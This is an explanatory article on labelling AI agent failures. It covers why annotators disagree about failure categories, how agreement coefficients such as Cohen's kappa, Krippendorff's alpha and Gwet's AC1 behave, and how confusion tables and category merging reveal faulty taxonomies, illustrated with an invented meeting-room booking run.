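# What annotator disagreement shows about categories of AI agent failure

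## How agent failures are labelled and why annotators disagree

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that pursues a task over many steps using tools. It may search the web, run code or send a request to a booking service. Every run leaves a trace, a step-by-step record of what the model wrote, which tools it called and what the tools returned. Developers read traces to find out why runs fail. When there are more than a few failures, they sort them with a failure taxonomy, a set of defined categories such as "invalid tool call" or "misread tool output". The person or model that assigns the categories is an annotator. Annotators work from a codebook, which contains definitions, examples and rules, including boundary rules for choosing between two similar categories.

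Two annotators with the same trace and the same codebook often choose different categories. The usual measure of quality is agreement, the rate at which independent annotators give the same label to the same item. Agreement can be low because annotators were careless, because the trace lacks the fact that would decide the matter, because the categories overlap, or because both annotators have reasons that hold up however much their labels are reviewed. Teams tend to assume carelessness. Developers decide what to repair from counts of failures by category, which don't show why annotators disagreed.

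### What an annotator has to decide

A full annotation records whether something went wrong, where in the trace it happened, what kind of failure it was, and whether the fault lay with the agent or with something outside it.

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) describe one way of labelling agent failures in *AgentRx*. Their annotators first marked every failure in a trace, including those from which the agent later recovered, and wrote a short description of each. They then picked out the critical step, the earliest failure from which the agent never recovered, and gave it exactly one of nine categories. Reading and labelling a trace took 20 to 24 minutes on average, and all 170 took 62.5 hours.

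Annotators can disagree even on the first of the four questions. Barke and colleagues count as a failure any point where the agent makes no progress toward a correct outcome. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that ends with the right answer but contains eight wasted search cycles and a check whose conclusion contradicts the reasoning behind it. Under Barke and colleagues' definition, this run would contain many failures, but an annotator who labels whole runs would call it a success. Repetition is an especially unreliable sign of failure. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), agents running on Google's Gemini-3-Flash repeated steps in 71% of their successful traces and 59% of their failed ones.

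Localization means marking where an error lies without saying what kind it is, and the result depends on the rule annotators follow. Annotators for *CodeTracer* (2026) start from the failing test and work backwards, asking at each step which earlier decision led to the error. Under the codebook in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), annotators mark every repeat of an unsuccessful search query, because the agent failed to adapt. If an agent sends the same hopeless query six times, this rule gives five faulty steps, while the AgentRx rule gives one.

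In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) label fault separately. They use Agentic for avoidable behaviour by the agent, Non-Agentic for conditions outside its control, and Mixed where both contribute. Other researchers treat failure attribution, which means identifying the step or agent that caused a run to fail, as a task in itself.

### One run, three labels

In an invented run, a user asks an agent to book the small meeting room for Thursday at two. The building has two small rooms. The agent picks one and sends a booking call with every field the tool's description requires. The tool returns only "Request failed". The agent repeats the identical call five times, gets the same message each time, then gives up and tells the user it could not make the booking.

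*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that Gemini-3-Flash, when it planned one step at a time, repeated a call with identical arguments in 30–45% of tasks on two question-answering benchmarks. It often did so right after a failure notice.

One annotator labels the booking run "repetition" because the agent received a failure notice after the first call and changed nothing. A second labels it "failure to ask for clarification" because the request matched two rooms and the agent guessed, then still did not ask the user when the guess failed. A third labels it "external tool fault" because the call was well formed and the service rejected it without giving a reason.

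None of the annotators has misread anything, and published taxonomies have a category for each label. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a taxonomy whose 14 failure modes include repetition and failure to ask for clarification. Li and colleagues discuss a case very close to this one. If an agent keeps retrying a failed call without using the error it received, they code the failure as poor self-regulation by the agent. If the request was valid and the outside service was unavailable, they code it as an external tool failure. Both descriptions may be true of the booking run.

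### Four causes of disagreement

The most useful guide to sorting out such cases comes from outside agent research. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects in law, education and general machine learning. Their interview guide asks separately about five kinds of trouble:

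- errors, where a label departs from the stated guidelines;
- ambiguous cases, where the guidelines leave more than one correct label;
- impossible cases, where the item does not hold enough information for anyone to label it;
- subjective cases, where the answer depends on personal values, tastes or opinions;
- identity, where it depends on who the annotator is whether a label is acceptable, as when a language model answers a question meant to elicit human preferences.

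The first four causes also apply to agent failures, with one change. Harvey and colleagues attribute ambiguity to the instructions, but in a failure taxonomy the categories themselves are often at fault, and clearer wording alone will not fix them. The causes of disagreement about a trace are therefore annotation error, missing or ambiguous evidence, scheme fault, and perspective difference.

An annotation error is a label that its own annotator would withdraw on a second look under the same codebook. Suppose a fourth annotator skims the booking trace, assumes that a call which fails six times must have lacked a field, and labels it an invalid tool call. That annotator would change the label after seeing the tool's description. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the human labels in TRAIL, a benchmark of 148 annotated traces,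 and describes a real case. An annotator chose "Resource Abuse" and explained that the agent kept calling a search tool with an empty string. The trace shows two searches, both with proper search terms, and the second was simpler because the tool had advised a less specific query. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which was scoring its own evaluation tool against these labels, so they had a motive to find fault with the labels. But they print the second search in full, and it supports their criticism.

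When the trace lacks evidence, a second look will not help. An annotator who sees only "Request failed" cannot tell why the booking failed. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) lists seven causes that a tool can diagnose when a call fails, including expired credentials, a missing permission and a reached rate limit. The right label for the booking run depends on the cause. If the agent had reached a rate limit, waiting and trying again was correct, so pausing between attempts was sensible. If its credentials had expired, no repeat could have worked, and the agent needed to log in again. In the study's scenarios, the tool has this information when the call fails, but a generic error message keeps it out of the trace.

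The available evidence can also support two readings, most often when the category concerns what the agent understood. For example, the trace doesn't show whether the agent noticed that two rooms matched the request unless the model wrote down its reasoning. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes the same pattern in agents that carry out research projects. Annotators found failures easier to settle when they left concrete evidence, such as code that contradicts the written report, than when they called for a judgement about the agent's thinking.

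Teams differ in how they label failures when the evidence is thin. The CodeTracer annotators could open the execution environment and check. When a failure in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* might have been either a reasoning error or an uninformative tool reply, annotators discussed it until they reached consensus. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends leaving the label unresolved and stating which observation is missing. This seems the soundest practice when checking is impossible, because a consensus label hides that the annotators didn't know the cause.

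A scheme fault is a defect in the categories, which may overlap, leave gaps, use the wrong level of detail, or mix several questions into one list. The booking run shows the problem with mixing questions. "Repetition" describes what the agent did, "failure to ask for clarification" describes what it didn't do, and "external tool fault" describes what was responsible. All three can be true at once. If annotators can choose only one label, each must decide which question to answer, and they disagree without contradicting one another. A scheme could record all three answers if it used facets, which are separate questions about the same failure, each with its own categories.

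Categories that answer the same question can also cause disagreement when they overlap. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) has separate categories for an agent that gets stuck repeating identical steps, misunderstands an error that a tool returned, fails to correct a mistake, or fails to retry or take an available fallback. The booking run could plausibly go under any of them. TRAIL shows the effect of a missing boundary rule in a case where an agent repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with malformed arguments. Madvil and colleagues found the error marked on the tool's step in two rounds of the loop and on the model's step in the next two, although the model had produced the bad arguments every time. Gaps in a taxonomy are harder to spot because annotators fill them with the nearest available label. MAST's 14 modes don't include a fault in an external tool, so the third annotator of the booking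 run would have to pick a category they believe is wrong.

Agreement also depends on how detailed the categories are. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), two language models sorted mistakes that human annotators had already located. Their kappa, which is agreement corrected for chance so that 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give, was 0.66 for broad families of failure and 0.30 for fine categories. The drop could be because the fine categories were badly separated or because the traces held too little evidence to tell good categories apart, and the two figures are not enough to show which.

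Now suppose that the first three causes of disagreement are absent. A server log shows that the booking service was down for ten minutes, the definitions are clear, and the annotators only have to give the main reason the user got no room. An annotator who maintains the agent blames the agent, because a competent one would have gone back to the user after the second failure and offered to try later. A colleague who maintains the services blames the outage, because no agent can book a room through a service that is down. They know the same facts, and neither changes their answer after an hour's discussion. This is a perspective difference, a disagreement in which each annotator's reason is still defensible after review.

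Annotators often disagree because they have different purposes in mind. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) gives the example of asking people whether an image contains a dog. Someone training a self-driving car cares about animals to avoid, while someone building a shop's search engine may want toy dogs included. Once the requester states the purpose, much of the disagreement goes away. Whether a disagreement reflects a fault in the scheme or a difference in perspective therefore depends partly on whether the taxonomy has one agreed purpose. A boundary rule can always settle the disagreement by choosing one reading, and Harvey and colleagues recommend better instructions and a refined set of categories for subjectivity as well as for ambiguity. Their advice works for a team with a single use in mind, but if the agent's maintainers and the service's maintainers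 both rely on the labels, a rule that favours one reading deprives the other group of information it needs.

### Why the cause matters

When disagreement comes from annotation errors, the remedy is training or more annotators. Pradhan and colleagues explain that a majority vote removes random mistakes if they are infrequent and independent, because few people will make a mistake on the same item. If annotators share a bias, the vote can amplify it. Extra annotators also cannot recover an error message that the tool never wrote, which requires better logging or a "cannot tell" label. If the labelling scheme is at fault, it needs new categories or rules. When annotators differ in perspective, the team should keep several labels, because adjudication, which settles a disagreement by choosing one final label, would discard a sound answer.

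Annotation managers often treat low agreement as annotator error, whatever the cause. Harvey and colleagues cite earlier research in which managers rejected large numbers of annotators for this reason and declined to pay them, although disagreement on that scale more likely pointed to unclear instructions or items that could not be labelled. They suggest two inexpensive checks. One is to have the same annotator label the same items again later, which helps to separate subjective cases from ambiguous ones. The other is to offer an option for items that nobody could label, which separates gaps in the data from gaps in the instructions. One count they cite found the first check in only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing.

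When developers skip the diagnosis, their repairs leave part of the problem in place. If annotators label a hundred runs like the booking run as repetition, the team adds a retry limit, and the agent gives up after two calls instead of six, but the user still has no room. If they label the runs as external tool fault, the team monitors the service more closely, but the agent still calls it repeatedly during the next outage. Li and colleagues attach much the same two repairs to their two codes.

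Among the 1,196 failures they extracted from GitHub, the two largest categories are external tool failure, with 315 cases, and misuse of a tool by the agent, with 178, so the boundary between them can affect many labels. Only ten failures are labelled Mixed. The codebook allows that label when agent and environment both contributed, or when the evidence does not show which was mainly responsible. The first situation calls for two repairs and the second for better logs, but the count does not distinguish between them.

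## How agreement is measured and what one number hides

Teams usually report annotator agreement as a single figure. The simplest is raw agreement, the share of labels that match. It can be high even when the annotators haven't read the traces. Two annotators who each mark one step in twenty at random will agree on about 90% of steps, nearly always because neither marked the step.

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

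kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa's numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and its denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Chance agreement is calculated by multiplying the shares of items that the two annotators put in each category, then adding the products. Kilem Gwet's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* gives an example in which two annotators sort 100 items into two categories and agree on 75. One annotator puts 55 items in the first category and the other puts 40 there. Chance agreement is 0.55 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.49, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.26 / 0.51, or 0.51.

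### Coefficients for other kinds of data

Cohen's kappa requires two annotators who both label every item. Fleiss' kappa allows more than two, but every item needs the same number of labels. Observed agreement is then the share of annotator pairs who chose the same label, averaged over the items. To calculate chance agreement, Fleiss pooled everyone's labels, squared each category's share of the total and added the squares. Because Cohen and Fleiss calculate chance agreement differently, Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, asks researchers who report a "kappa" to say which one they mean.

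Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It suits projects with missing labels. Researchers can also count some disagreements as worse than others, so that severity scores of 1 and 5 differ more than scores of 1 and 2. With unordered categories and no missing labels, alpha differs from Fleiss' kappa only by a small-sample correction. Alpha also differs slightly from Cohen's kappa when there are two annotators and complete data, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for language researchers, equates the two. On Gwet's table, alpha is 0.501 and Cohen's kappa is 0.510, and the gap widens when the two annotators use a category at very different rates.

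Gwet proposed AC1 for data in which one category dominates. He assumed that annotators guess on only some items and that only those items can produce chance agreement. Nobody can observe the guesses, so he estimated them from the labels, taking a more even split between categories as a sign of more guessing. AC1 has the same form as kappa, but with two categories it sets chance agreement at 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of items that the annotators put in one of the categories. AC2 extends the method to ordered scores. On Gwet's table AC1 is also 0.501, so the choice of coefficient hardly matters when the categories are fairly balanced.

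### When failures are rare

The choice of coefficient matters a great deal when most steps are fine. Suppose two annotators label 100 steps as faulty or fine and agree on 90. If each marks 50 steps as faulty, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80. If each marks only ten, with five in common, chance agreement rises to 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa drops to 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. The chance term in AC1 falls to 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so AC1 is 0.72 / 0.82, or 0.88.

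| Steps each annotator marks | Steps both mark | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.11 | 0.76 |

In the last row, each annotator marks ten steps and they have none in common, the worst possible result for that many marks, yet AC1 is still 0.76. Vach and Gerke (2023) use the same proportions to make their case in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. They point out that 2p(1 − p) is the probability that two independent annotators with the same marking rate p will disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, and for a fixed level of observed agreement it rises as the marked category gets rarer.

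Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend AC1 in all cases. Three evaluators in their study recorded whether each of 57 clinical trials had randomised individuals or whole communities. Raw agreement was 84%, kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. Zec and colleagues regard the kappa as a statistical paradox and the AC1 as plausible. But the evaluators put four, none and six trials in the "community" category, so all three never agreed on a trial there. The low kappa reflects this failure to agree on the rare category. Its confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data, ran from −1 to 1, which means that 57 trials were too few to draw any conclusion about the rare category. The high AC1 doesn't show the lack of agreement on that category or the shortage of data.

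For failure labelling, kappa is usually the more useful of the two, because developers want to know whether annotators find the same failures, and most failure categories are rare. In the middle row of the table, only half of the steps that each annotator marked were also marked by the other. Their kappa of 0.44 does not mean that their definition of a fault is worse than the one that produced 0.80, because an agent that fails less often tends to produce lower kappas under the same codebook. It is safest to publish the table of counts, so that readers can calculate any coefficient they like.

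Ordered scores have the same problem when annotators use only part of the scale. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), annotators rated model outputs from 0 to 10. Alpha averaged 0.157 and AC2 0.764 on the same ratings. In 73% of pairs, the two ratings were within one point of each other, so the low alpha came mainly from the narrow range of scores.

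### What else moves the number

Adding categories can raise kappa. Suppose two annotators each pick the right category 85% of the time and otherwise choose at random among the rest, and every category is equally common. Kappa is 0.49 with two categories and 0.69 with ten, because random choices seldom coincide when there are ten to choose from. In practice, longer lists also contain finer distinctions, and the added difficulty for annotators can outweigh this effect. Adding eight unused categories to the two in the top row of the table leaves kappa at 0.80 but raises AC1 to 0.89, because the general formula for AC1 divides by the number of categories minus one.

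If annotators may give a failure several labels, the team must decide what counts as a match. For the failed room booking, one annotator might choose "repetition" and "failure to ask for clarification" from MAST's 14 modes, while another chooses only "repetition". They disagree if a match requires identical sets of labels, but agree if one shared label is enough. If the team treats each mode as a separate yes-or-no question, they agree on 13 of 14, but 12 of those are modes that neither chose. Alpha can give partial credit for overlapping sets. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio think such weighted coefficients suit many annotation tasks, but warn that their values are even harder to interpret.

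Localization requires a similar decision about what counts as a match. James describes a common method for marked passages, which treats one annotator's marks as predictions and the other's as the answer key, then calculates an F1 score. This score is twice the number of shared marks divided by the total number of marks from both annotators. The annotators who each marked ten steps and shared five get an F1 of 0.50. The method normally requires exact matches. If one annotator marks the model's malformed tool call and the other marks the error message in the next step, they score zero for that failure, though they may have noticed the same problem. Allowing a difference of one step would count the two marks as full agreement. F1 doesn't correct for chance, and James notes that it has no standard scale for judging whether a score is good.

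Measured agreement also depends on the unit being compared. Two annotators might each mark one step of a 50-step trace as faulty but choose different steps. A paper could then truthfully report that they agree completely that the trace contains a fault, that they agree on 96% of the steps (48 of 50), or that their kappa for the steps is slightly below zero.

Small samples make agreement scores less certain, which teams can show with a confidence interval. Annotrace, the workbench by Huang and colleagues, calculates kappa for any two sets of labels on the same traces. In a demonstration, two language models labelled six runs and agreed on 20 of 22 answers (91%), with a kappa of 0.82. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval for that kappa from about 0.58 to 1. This interval is probably too narrow, because it assumes the answers are independent, and several came from the same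 run. With 2,200 independent answers and the same kappa, the interval would run from about 0.80 to 0.84.

### The Landis and Koch scale

Many papers translate kappa into words using a scale from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). Values from 0 to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, an analysis of how two neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis.

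Other authors use different labels or cutoffs. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives a version by the statistician Douglas Altman that replaces "slight" with "poor" and "substantial" with "good". Artstein reports that computational linguists generally treat values above 0.8 as reliable and accept somewhat lower ones in certain circumstances. Krippendorff has warned that a value of 0.6 may simply reflect chance, according to Halpin (2024) in *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding*, although 0.6 is at the top of Landis and Koch's "moderate" band. On Annotrace's 22 answers, one more disagreement would have lowered kappa to about 0.73 and changed its label from "almost perfect" to "substantial".

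Researchers also apply Landis and Koch's terms, such as "moderate" and "substantial", to AC1, for which Landis and Koch never intended them. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013) studied pairs of clinicians who diagnosed personality disorders. For one pair and one disorder, the same diagnoses gave a kappa of 0.565, or "moderate", and an AC1 of 0.757, or "substantial". Because a team can get a better term by switching coefficients, the term means little without the coefficient's name. How much agreement is enough depends on how the team will use the labels. A team choosing which of two large groups of failures to repair first can tolerate labels that would be too unreliable for tracking a rare and dangerous kind of failure.

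### Who agreed with whom

Agreement counts as evidence about a codebook only if the annotators worked independently. Artstein explains that agreement should come from a shared understanding of the written guidelines, and that annotators who discuss individual cases may agree because of the discussion. Halpin adds that people who wrote a codebook together may be able to reproduce one another's labels when outsiders cannot. A high kappa between two people who created a failure taxonomy may therefore depend on unwritten conventions. James cites research suggesting that tight deadlines push annotators towards superficial judgements, which may also raise agreement for the wrong reasons.

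A team can compare a model's labels with those of people, other models, or the same model on repeated runs. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes the first and last of these comparisons on the TRAIL traces. Claude Sonnet 4 scored each trace five times on six aspects of the agent's behaviour. Its scores agreed most across runs on execution efficiency, with an alpha of 0.934. On that aspect, however, it gave the same score as a human annotator on only 36% of test traces, the lowest figure of the six, even after Jia and colleagues merged the two middle scores. The model was usually within one point of the human. Jia and colleagues suspect that it was marking agents down for errors unrelated to efficiency, which would mean that it was consistently applying a different definition of efficiency from the annotator's.

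Across all six aspects, the model matched the human score 73% of the time. This figure is hard to judge without knowing how often two people scoring the same traces independently would match. It would be impressive if they matched 75% of the time, but poor if they matched 95%. The study doesn't include that rate, because one person scored the traces and a second person checked those scores.

Jia and colleagues also tried to improve agreement between repeated runs, using a program that rewrites a judge's instructions and keeps the versions whose scores vary least. For the judge of plan quality, alpha rose from 0.628 to 0.814. The new instructions had more detailed scoring rules, which may well have made the category clearer. But a judge that gave every plan the same score would also show no variation, so selecting for low variation does not distinguish a clearer category from a more rigidly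 scored one.

Two different models provide stronger evidence than one model run twice, but weaker evidence than two independent judges would. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better and checked their choices against trusted answers. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each. The judges' errors had an average correlation r of 0.206, so they tended to be wrong about the same items. Hossain and colleagues estimate that n judges are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, which comes to 3.5 for this panel.

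Models from one family can agree because shared training data and methods give them the same blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer, and that this inflated the scores of models from the judge's own provider in particular. An annotator model might likewise overlook an agent's mistake because it would have made the same one. Judges from different providers can also make correlated errors. The three most accurate judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and by the same formula the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

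These experiments concern preferences and answer checking, so the exact figures may not carry over to failure categories. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern in a task closer to applying a codebook. Models that scored work against written criteria agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Possible reasons include overly literal reading of the criteria, reluctance to award top marks, and shared training, but the data could not distinguish among them.

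The kappa of 0.82 in Annotrace is weak evidence about the categories, even apart from the small sample. It measures agreement between two models, with no human labels. Both models received identical questions, so if they read an ambiguous question the same way, the ambiguity does not lower kappa. Annotrace can also have a model propose the categories and fill in answers before a person starts work. The person can change any answer, and the software records whether each one came from the model or the person. But someone who accepts the model's suggestions will agree with the model because of them. To measure agreement between people and models, a team should have people label at least some traces before they see the model's answers.

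### Why the cause stays hidden

Even with independent annotators and a large sample, an overall coefficient can hide a category that annotators cannot apply consistently. Artstein describes a project in which four annotators rated how well a computer character's replies fitted a conversation. Alpha was 0.786 overall but only 0.097, barely better than chance, for replies that dodged a question, which made up about half of the data. The annotators agreed that dodges generally fitted badly, but not on which ones fitted worse. Artstein also constructs an example with 100 questions and 100 statements, where annotators must pick out offers such as "Would you like some tea?" Alpha is 0.698 for the whole set, 0.058 for the questions and 0.187 for the statements. The annotators can separate questions from statements but cannot reliably identify an offer in either. Similarly, annotators of agent traces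 might easily tell failed tool calls from wrong final answers but disagree about what caused either.

Calculating a coefficient for each part of the data shows where agreement is low, but not why. Suppose two annotators sort 100 failures into agent faults and tool faults, each using both labels equally often, and agree on 90. Kappa is 0.80. The ten disagreements might come from annotation errors, missing evidence, a flaw in the category scheme or differences in perspective. The formula uses only the label counts, so kappa is 0.80 whatever the cause, and the team has to examine the ten traces to find it.

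## Which patterns of disagreement point to a faulty category

Before rereading any traces, a team can check which categories the annotators chose when they disagreed. Suppose two annotators sort 200 failures into four equally common categories and agree on 152. Raw agreement is 0.76 and chance agreement is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, so kappa is 0.51 / 0.75, or 0.68. The other 48 failures could be distributed across the pairs of categories in very different ways. In the tables below, rows give one annotator's choice and columns give the other's.

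In case A, the disagreements fall evenly on every pair of categories:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 38 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 38 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 38 |

In case B, they all lie between categories 3 and 4:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 26 | 24 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 26 |

Merging categories 3 and 4 removes eight disagreements in case A. Raw agreement rises to 0.80, but chance agreement rises to 0.375, so kappa stays at 0.68 (0.425 / 0.625). In case B, the merge removes all 48 disagreements and kappa rises to 1.

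Case A would result if 136 of the failures were obvious and both annotators guessed independently on the other 64. They would match by luck on 16 of those and differ on 48, four in each off-diagonal cell. They might be guessing because they read too quickly or because the traces don't show what went wrong, and neither problem is specific to one category.

In case B the annotators agree completely about which 100 failures belong in category 3 or 4. Within that group they choose the same category for 52 failures, and they would match on about 50 if they tossed coins. The definitions of 3 and 4 may overlap, or they may be clear but the traces may lack the information needed to apply them. If category 3 were "expired credentials" and category 4 "rate limit reached", a tool that returns only "Request failed" would produce the same table. Disagreement concentrated between two categories therefore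 shows the team where to look, but they still have to find out whether the problem is in the definitions or the traces.

A faulty taxonomy can also produce scattered disagreements. When a single list mixes categories that answer different questions, as with the three labels for the failed room booking, one annotator may choose a category for what the agent did while another chooses one for what was responsible. Because this can happen with any category of either kind, the disagreements spread over many pairs, much as in case A.

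### Confusion tables and kappa by category

*Multimethod latent class analysis* (Nussbeck and Eid, 2015) describes statistical models for different patterns of disagreement in tables like these, which are called confusion tables. Under quasi-independence, when two annotators disagree, one's label gives no information about the other's, as in case A. Nussbeck and Eid interpret a good fit as a mixture of obvious cases, on which annotators agree, and ambiguous ones, on which their labels are unrelated. Under quasi-symmetry, annotators may confuse particular pairs of categories, and do so equally in both directions after adjusting for how often each annotator uses each category. Case B fits this model, but it also fits quasi-independence, because annotators who guessed between 3 and 4 on 96 of the failures would produce the same table. Researchers therefore need to look at the table itself even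 when a model fits well.

A confusion table can show which categories raters mix up, even if no one has decided which rater was right. In *Reverse-engineering psychological resilience*, raters sorted questionnaire items by whether they concerned a process, a trait or the environment. They confused process with trait most often (10.67%), followed by trait with environment (6.88%) and process with environment (1.38%). Anyone revising those definitions would start with process and trait.

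The table is hard to read when there are many categories. MAST's 14 failure modes form 91 pairs, most of which will have few or no disagreements in a modest sample. Calculating kappa for each category gives a shorter summary. This treats the category as a yes-or-no question, and *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) notes that it amounts to Fleiss' kappa with two options, "selected" and "not selected". In case A, kappa is 0.68 for all four categories. In case B, it is 1 for categories 1 and 2 and 0.36 for categories 3 and 4. Warrens (2014) considers such coefficients more informative than a single kappa whenever there are three or more categories.

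Kappa by category also works when annotators can give one failure several labels, but it doesn't show which categories they confuse with each other. If four categories have low kappas, the cause could be two confusable pairs or confusion among all four, so the team has to check the confusion table. Kappa also tends to fall as a category gets rarer, so a low value is stronger evidence of a faulty category when both a more common category and a rarer one have higher kappas.

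### The merging test

The quickest way to check a suspect pair of categories is to merge them and recalculate agreement. *In vivo dynamic optical coherence tomography of human skin* (2025) describes a study in which graders scored the visibility of features in skin scans as 0, 1 or 2. The correlation between graders averaged only 0.62, and the paper suggests that they may have understood the difference between 1 and 2 differently. When those two scores were combined into "visible", graders agreed more than 90% of the time in 40 of 48 comparisons. This gives the explanation some support, but less than it seems, because the second measure is raw agreement rather than correlation, and raw agreement can't fall when categories merge.

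Using kappa throughout avoids that problem but leaves another. Some merger will usually raise kappa even if every category is sound, a problem summed up in the title of Warrens (2010), *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*. Tables like case A are an exception because they satisfy a condition under which no merger can change kappa. The statistician Schouten found this condition, as *On Agreement Tables with Constant Kappa Values* recounts. In case B, merging categories 1 and 2 instead of 3 and 4 lowers kappa from 0.68 to 0.62.

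A team should try merging each pair of categories (four categories make six pairs) and see whether one merger raises agreement much more than the others. It should then test that merger on new failures, since the best of six results will look good partly by luck. Even a large, repeatable rise doesn't mean the team should merge the categories permanently, because they may call for different repairs.

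### Measuring whether annotators can tell two categories apart

Darroch and McCloud, two statisticians, proposed a measure in 1986 that applies to a single pair of categories. They called it the degree of distinguishability. For categories 3 and 4 it is

distinguishability = 1 − (n₃₄ × n₄₃) / (n₃₃ × n₄₄)

where n₃₄ is the number of failures that one annotator put in category 3 and the other in category 4. A value of 0 means that annotators cannot tell the two apart, and 1 is the maximum. In case A the result for every pair is 1 − (4 × 4) / (38 × 38), or 0.99. In case B it is 1 − (24 × 24) / (26 × 26), or 0.15, for categories 3 and 4, and 1 for all other pairs. The case A figure looks excellent for annotators who disagreed on nearly a quarter of the failures, so it is better to compare pairs with one another than to judge a value on its own.

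Bruce and Wiebe, in *Word-Sense Distinguishability and Inter-Coder Agreement*, used the measure to revise a set of categories. Five judges assigned one of six dictionary senses to each of 2,369 uses of the noun "interest" in the *Wall Street Journal*. Nearly every pair of senses scored close to 1. The exception was "readiness to give attention" and "quality of causing attention to be given". These two senses had a distinguishability of 0.006 for judges A and B, who were new to tagging word senses, and 1.000 for judges C and D, project members who had done it before.

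Two experienced judges could separate those two senses but two novices could not, which suggests that training or fuller instructions might have been enough, without changing the categories. Bruce and Wiebe had given only minimal instructions, and thought that examples and default rules would probably have improved agreement. Instead, they removed judge E, whose labels were least like the others', which raised kappa among the judges from 0.874 to 0.898. Merging the two senses raised it to 0.916, but also removed a distinction that C and D could draw. The evidence that they could draw it is thin, because they agreed on the rarer sense only ten times and, as members of the project, may have shared unwritten conventions.

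Bruce and Wiebe's tables also show a weakness in the measure. Judges C and E have a distinguishability of 1.000 for the same two senses, yet E chose "quality of causing attention" for 131 of the 368 uses that C had labelled "readiness to give attention". The opposite confusion never occurred, so the product in the formula is zero. The measure therefore misses a large difference in the totals, since E used "quality of causing attention" 149 times and C only 12 times. Valet and Mary (2011), in *Power estimation of tests in log-linear non-uniform association models for ordinal agreement*, treat how well raters can distinguish categories and how readily each rater uses them as separate components of reliability. A one-sided pattern means that two annotators put the boundary between the categories in different places. One of them may have misread the codebook, or the codebook may not define the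 boundary.

Small samples can hide a pair of categories that raters cannot tell apart. Valet and Mary simulated two raters using a five-step scale on which one adjacent pair was indistinguishable and the other adjacent pairs had a distinguishability of 0.67. Their statistical test detected the difference in 34% of simulations with 50 items, 57% with 100 and 85% with 200. When the raters used some steps much more than others, the detection rate with 200 items was only 54%. Most failure taxonomies have more than five categories, several of them rare, so the absence of an obvious bad pair in a few hundred labelled failures is weak evidence that raters can distinguish all the categories.

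### Asking the same annotator again

Once a team has found a suspect pair, it can ask the annotators to relabel some of the failures under the same codebook. The annotators should not see their earlier labels or anyone else's, and the team should mix the contested failures with ones everyone agreed on. Otherwise annotators may guess which labels are in doubt and change them for that reason.

An annotator who changes a label and can point to something they missed in the trace made an annotation error the first time. If both annotators repeat their original labels, carelessness is unlikely. They probably read the codebook differently or have different perspectives, and a team can better tell which by having each annotator review the other's reasons. Annotators who switch back and forth between the same two categories are harder to interpret.

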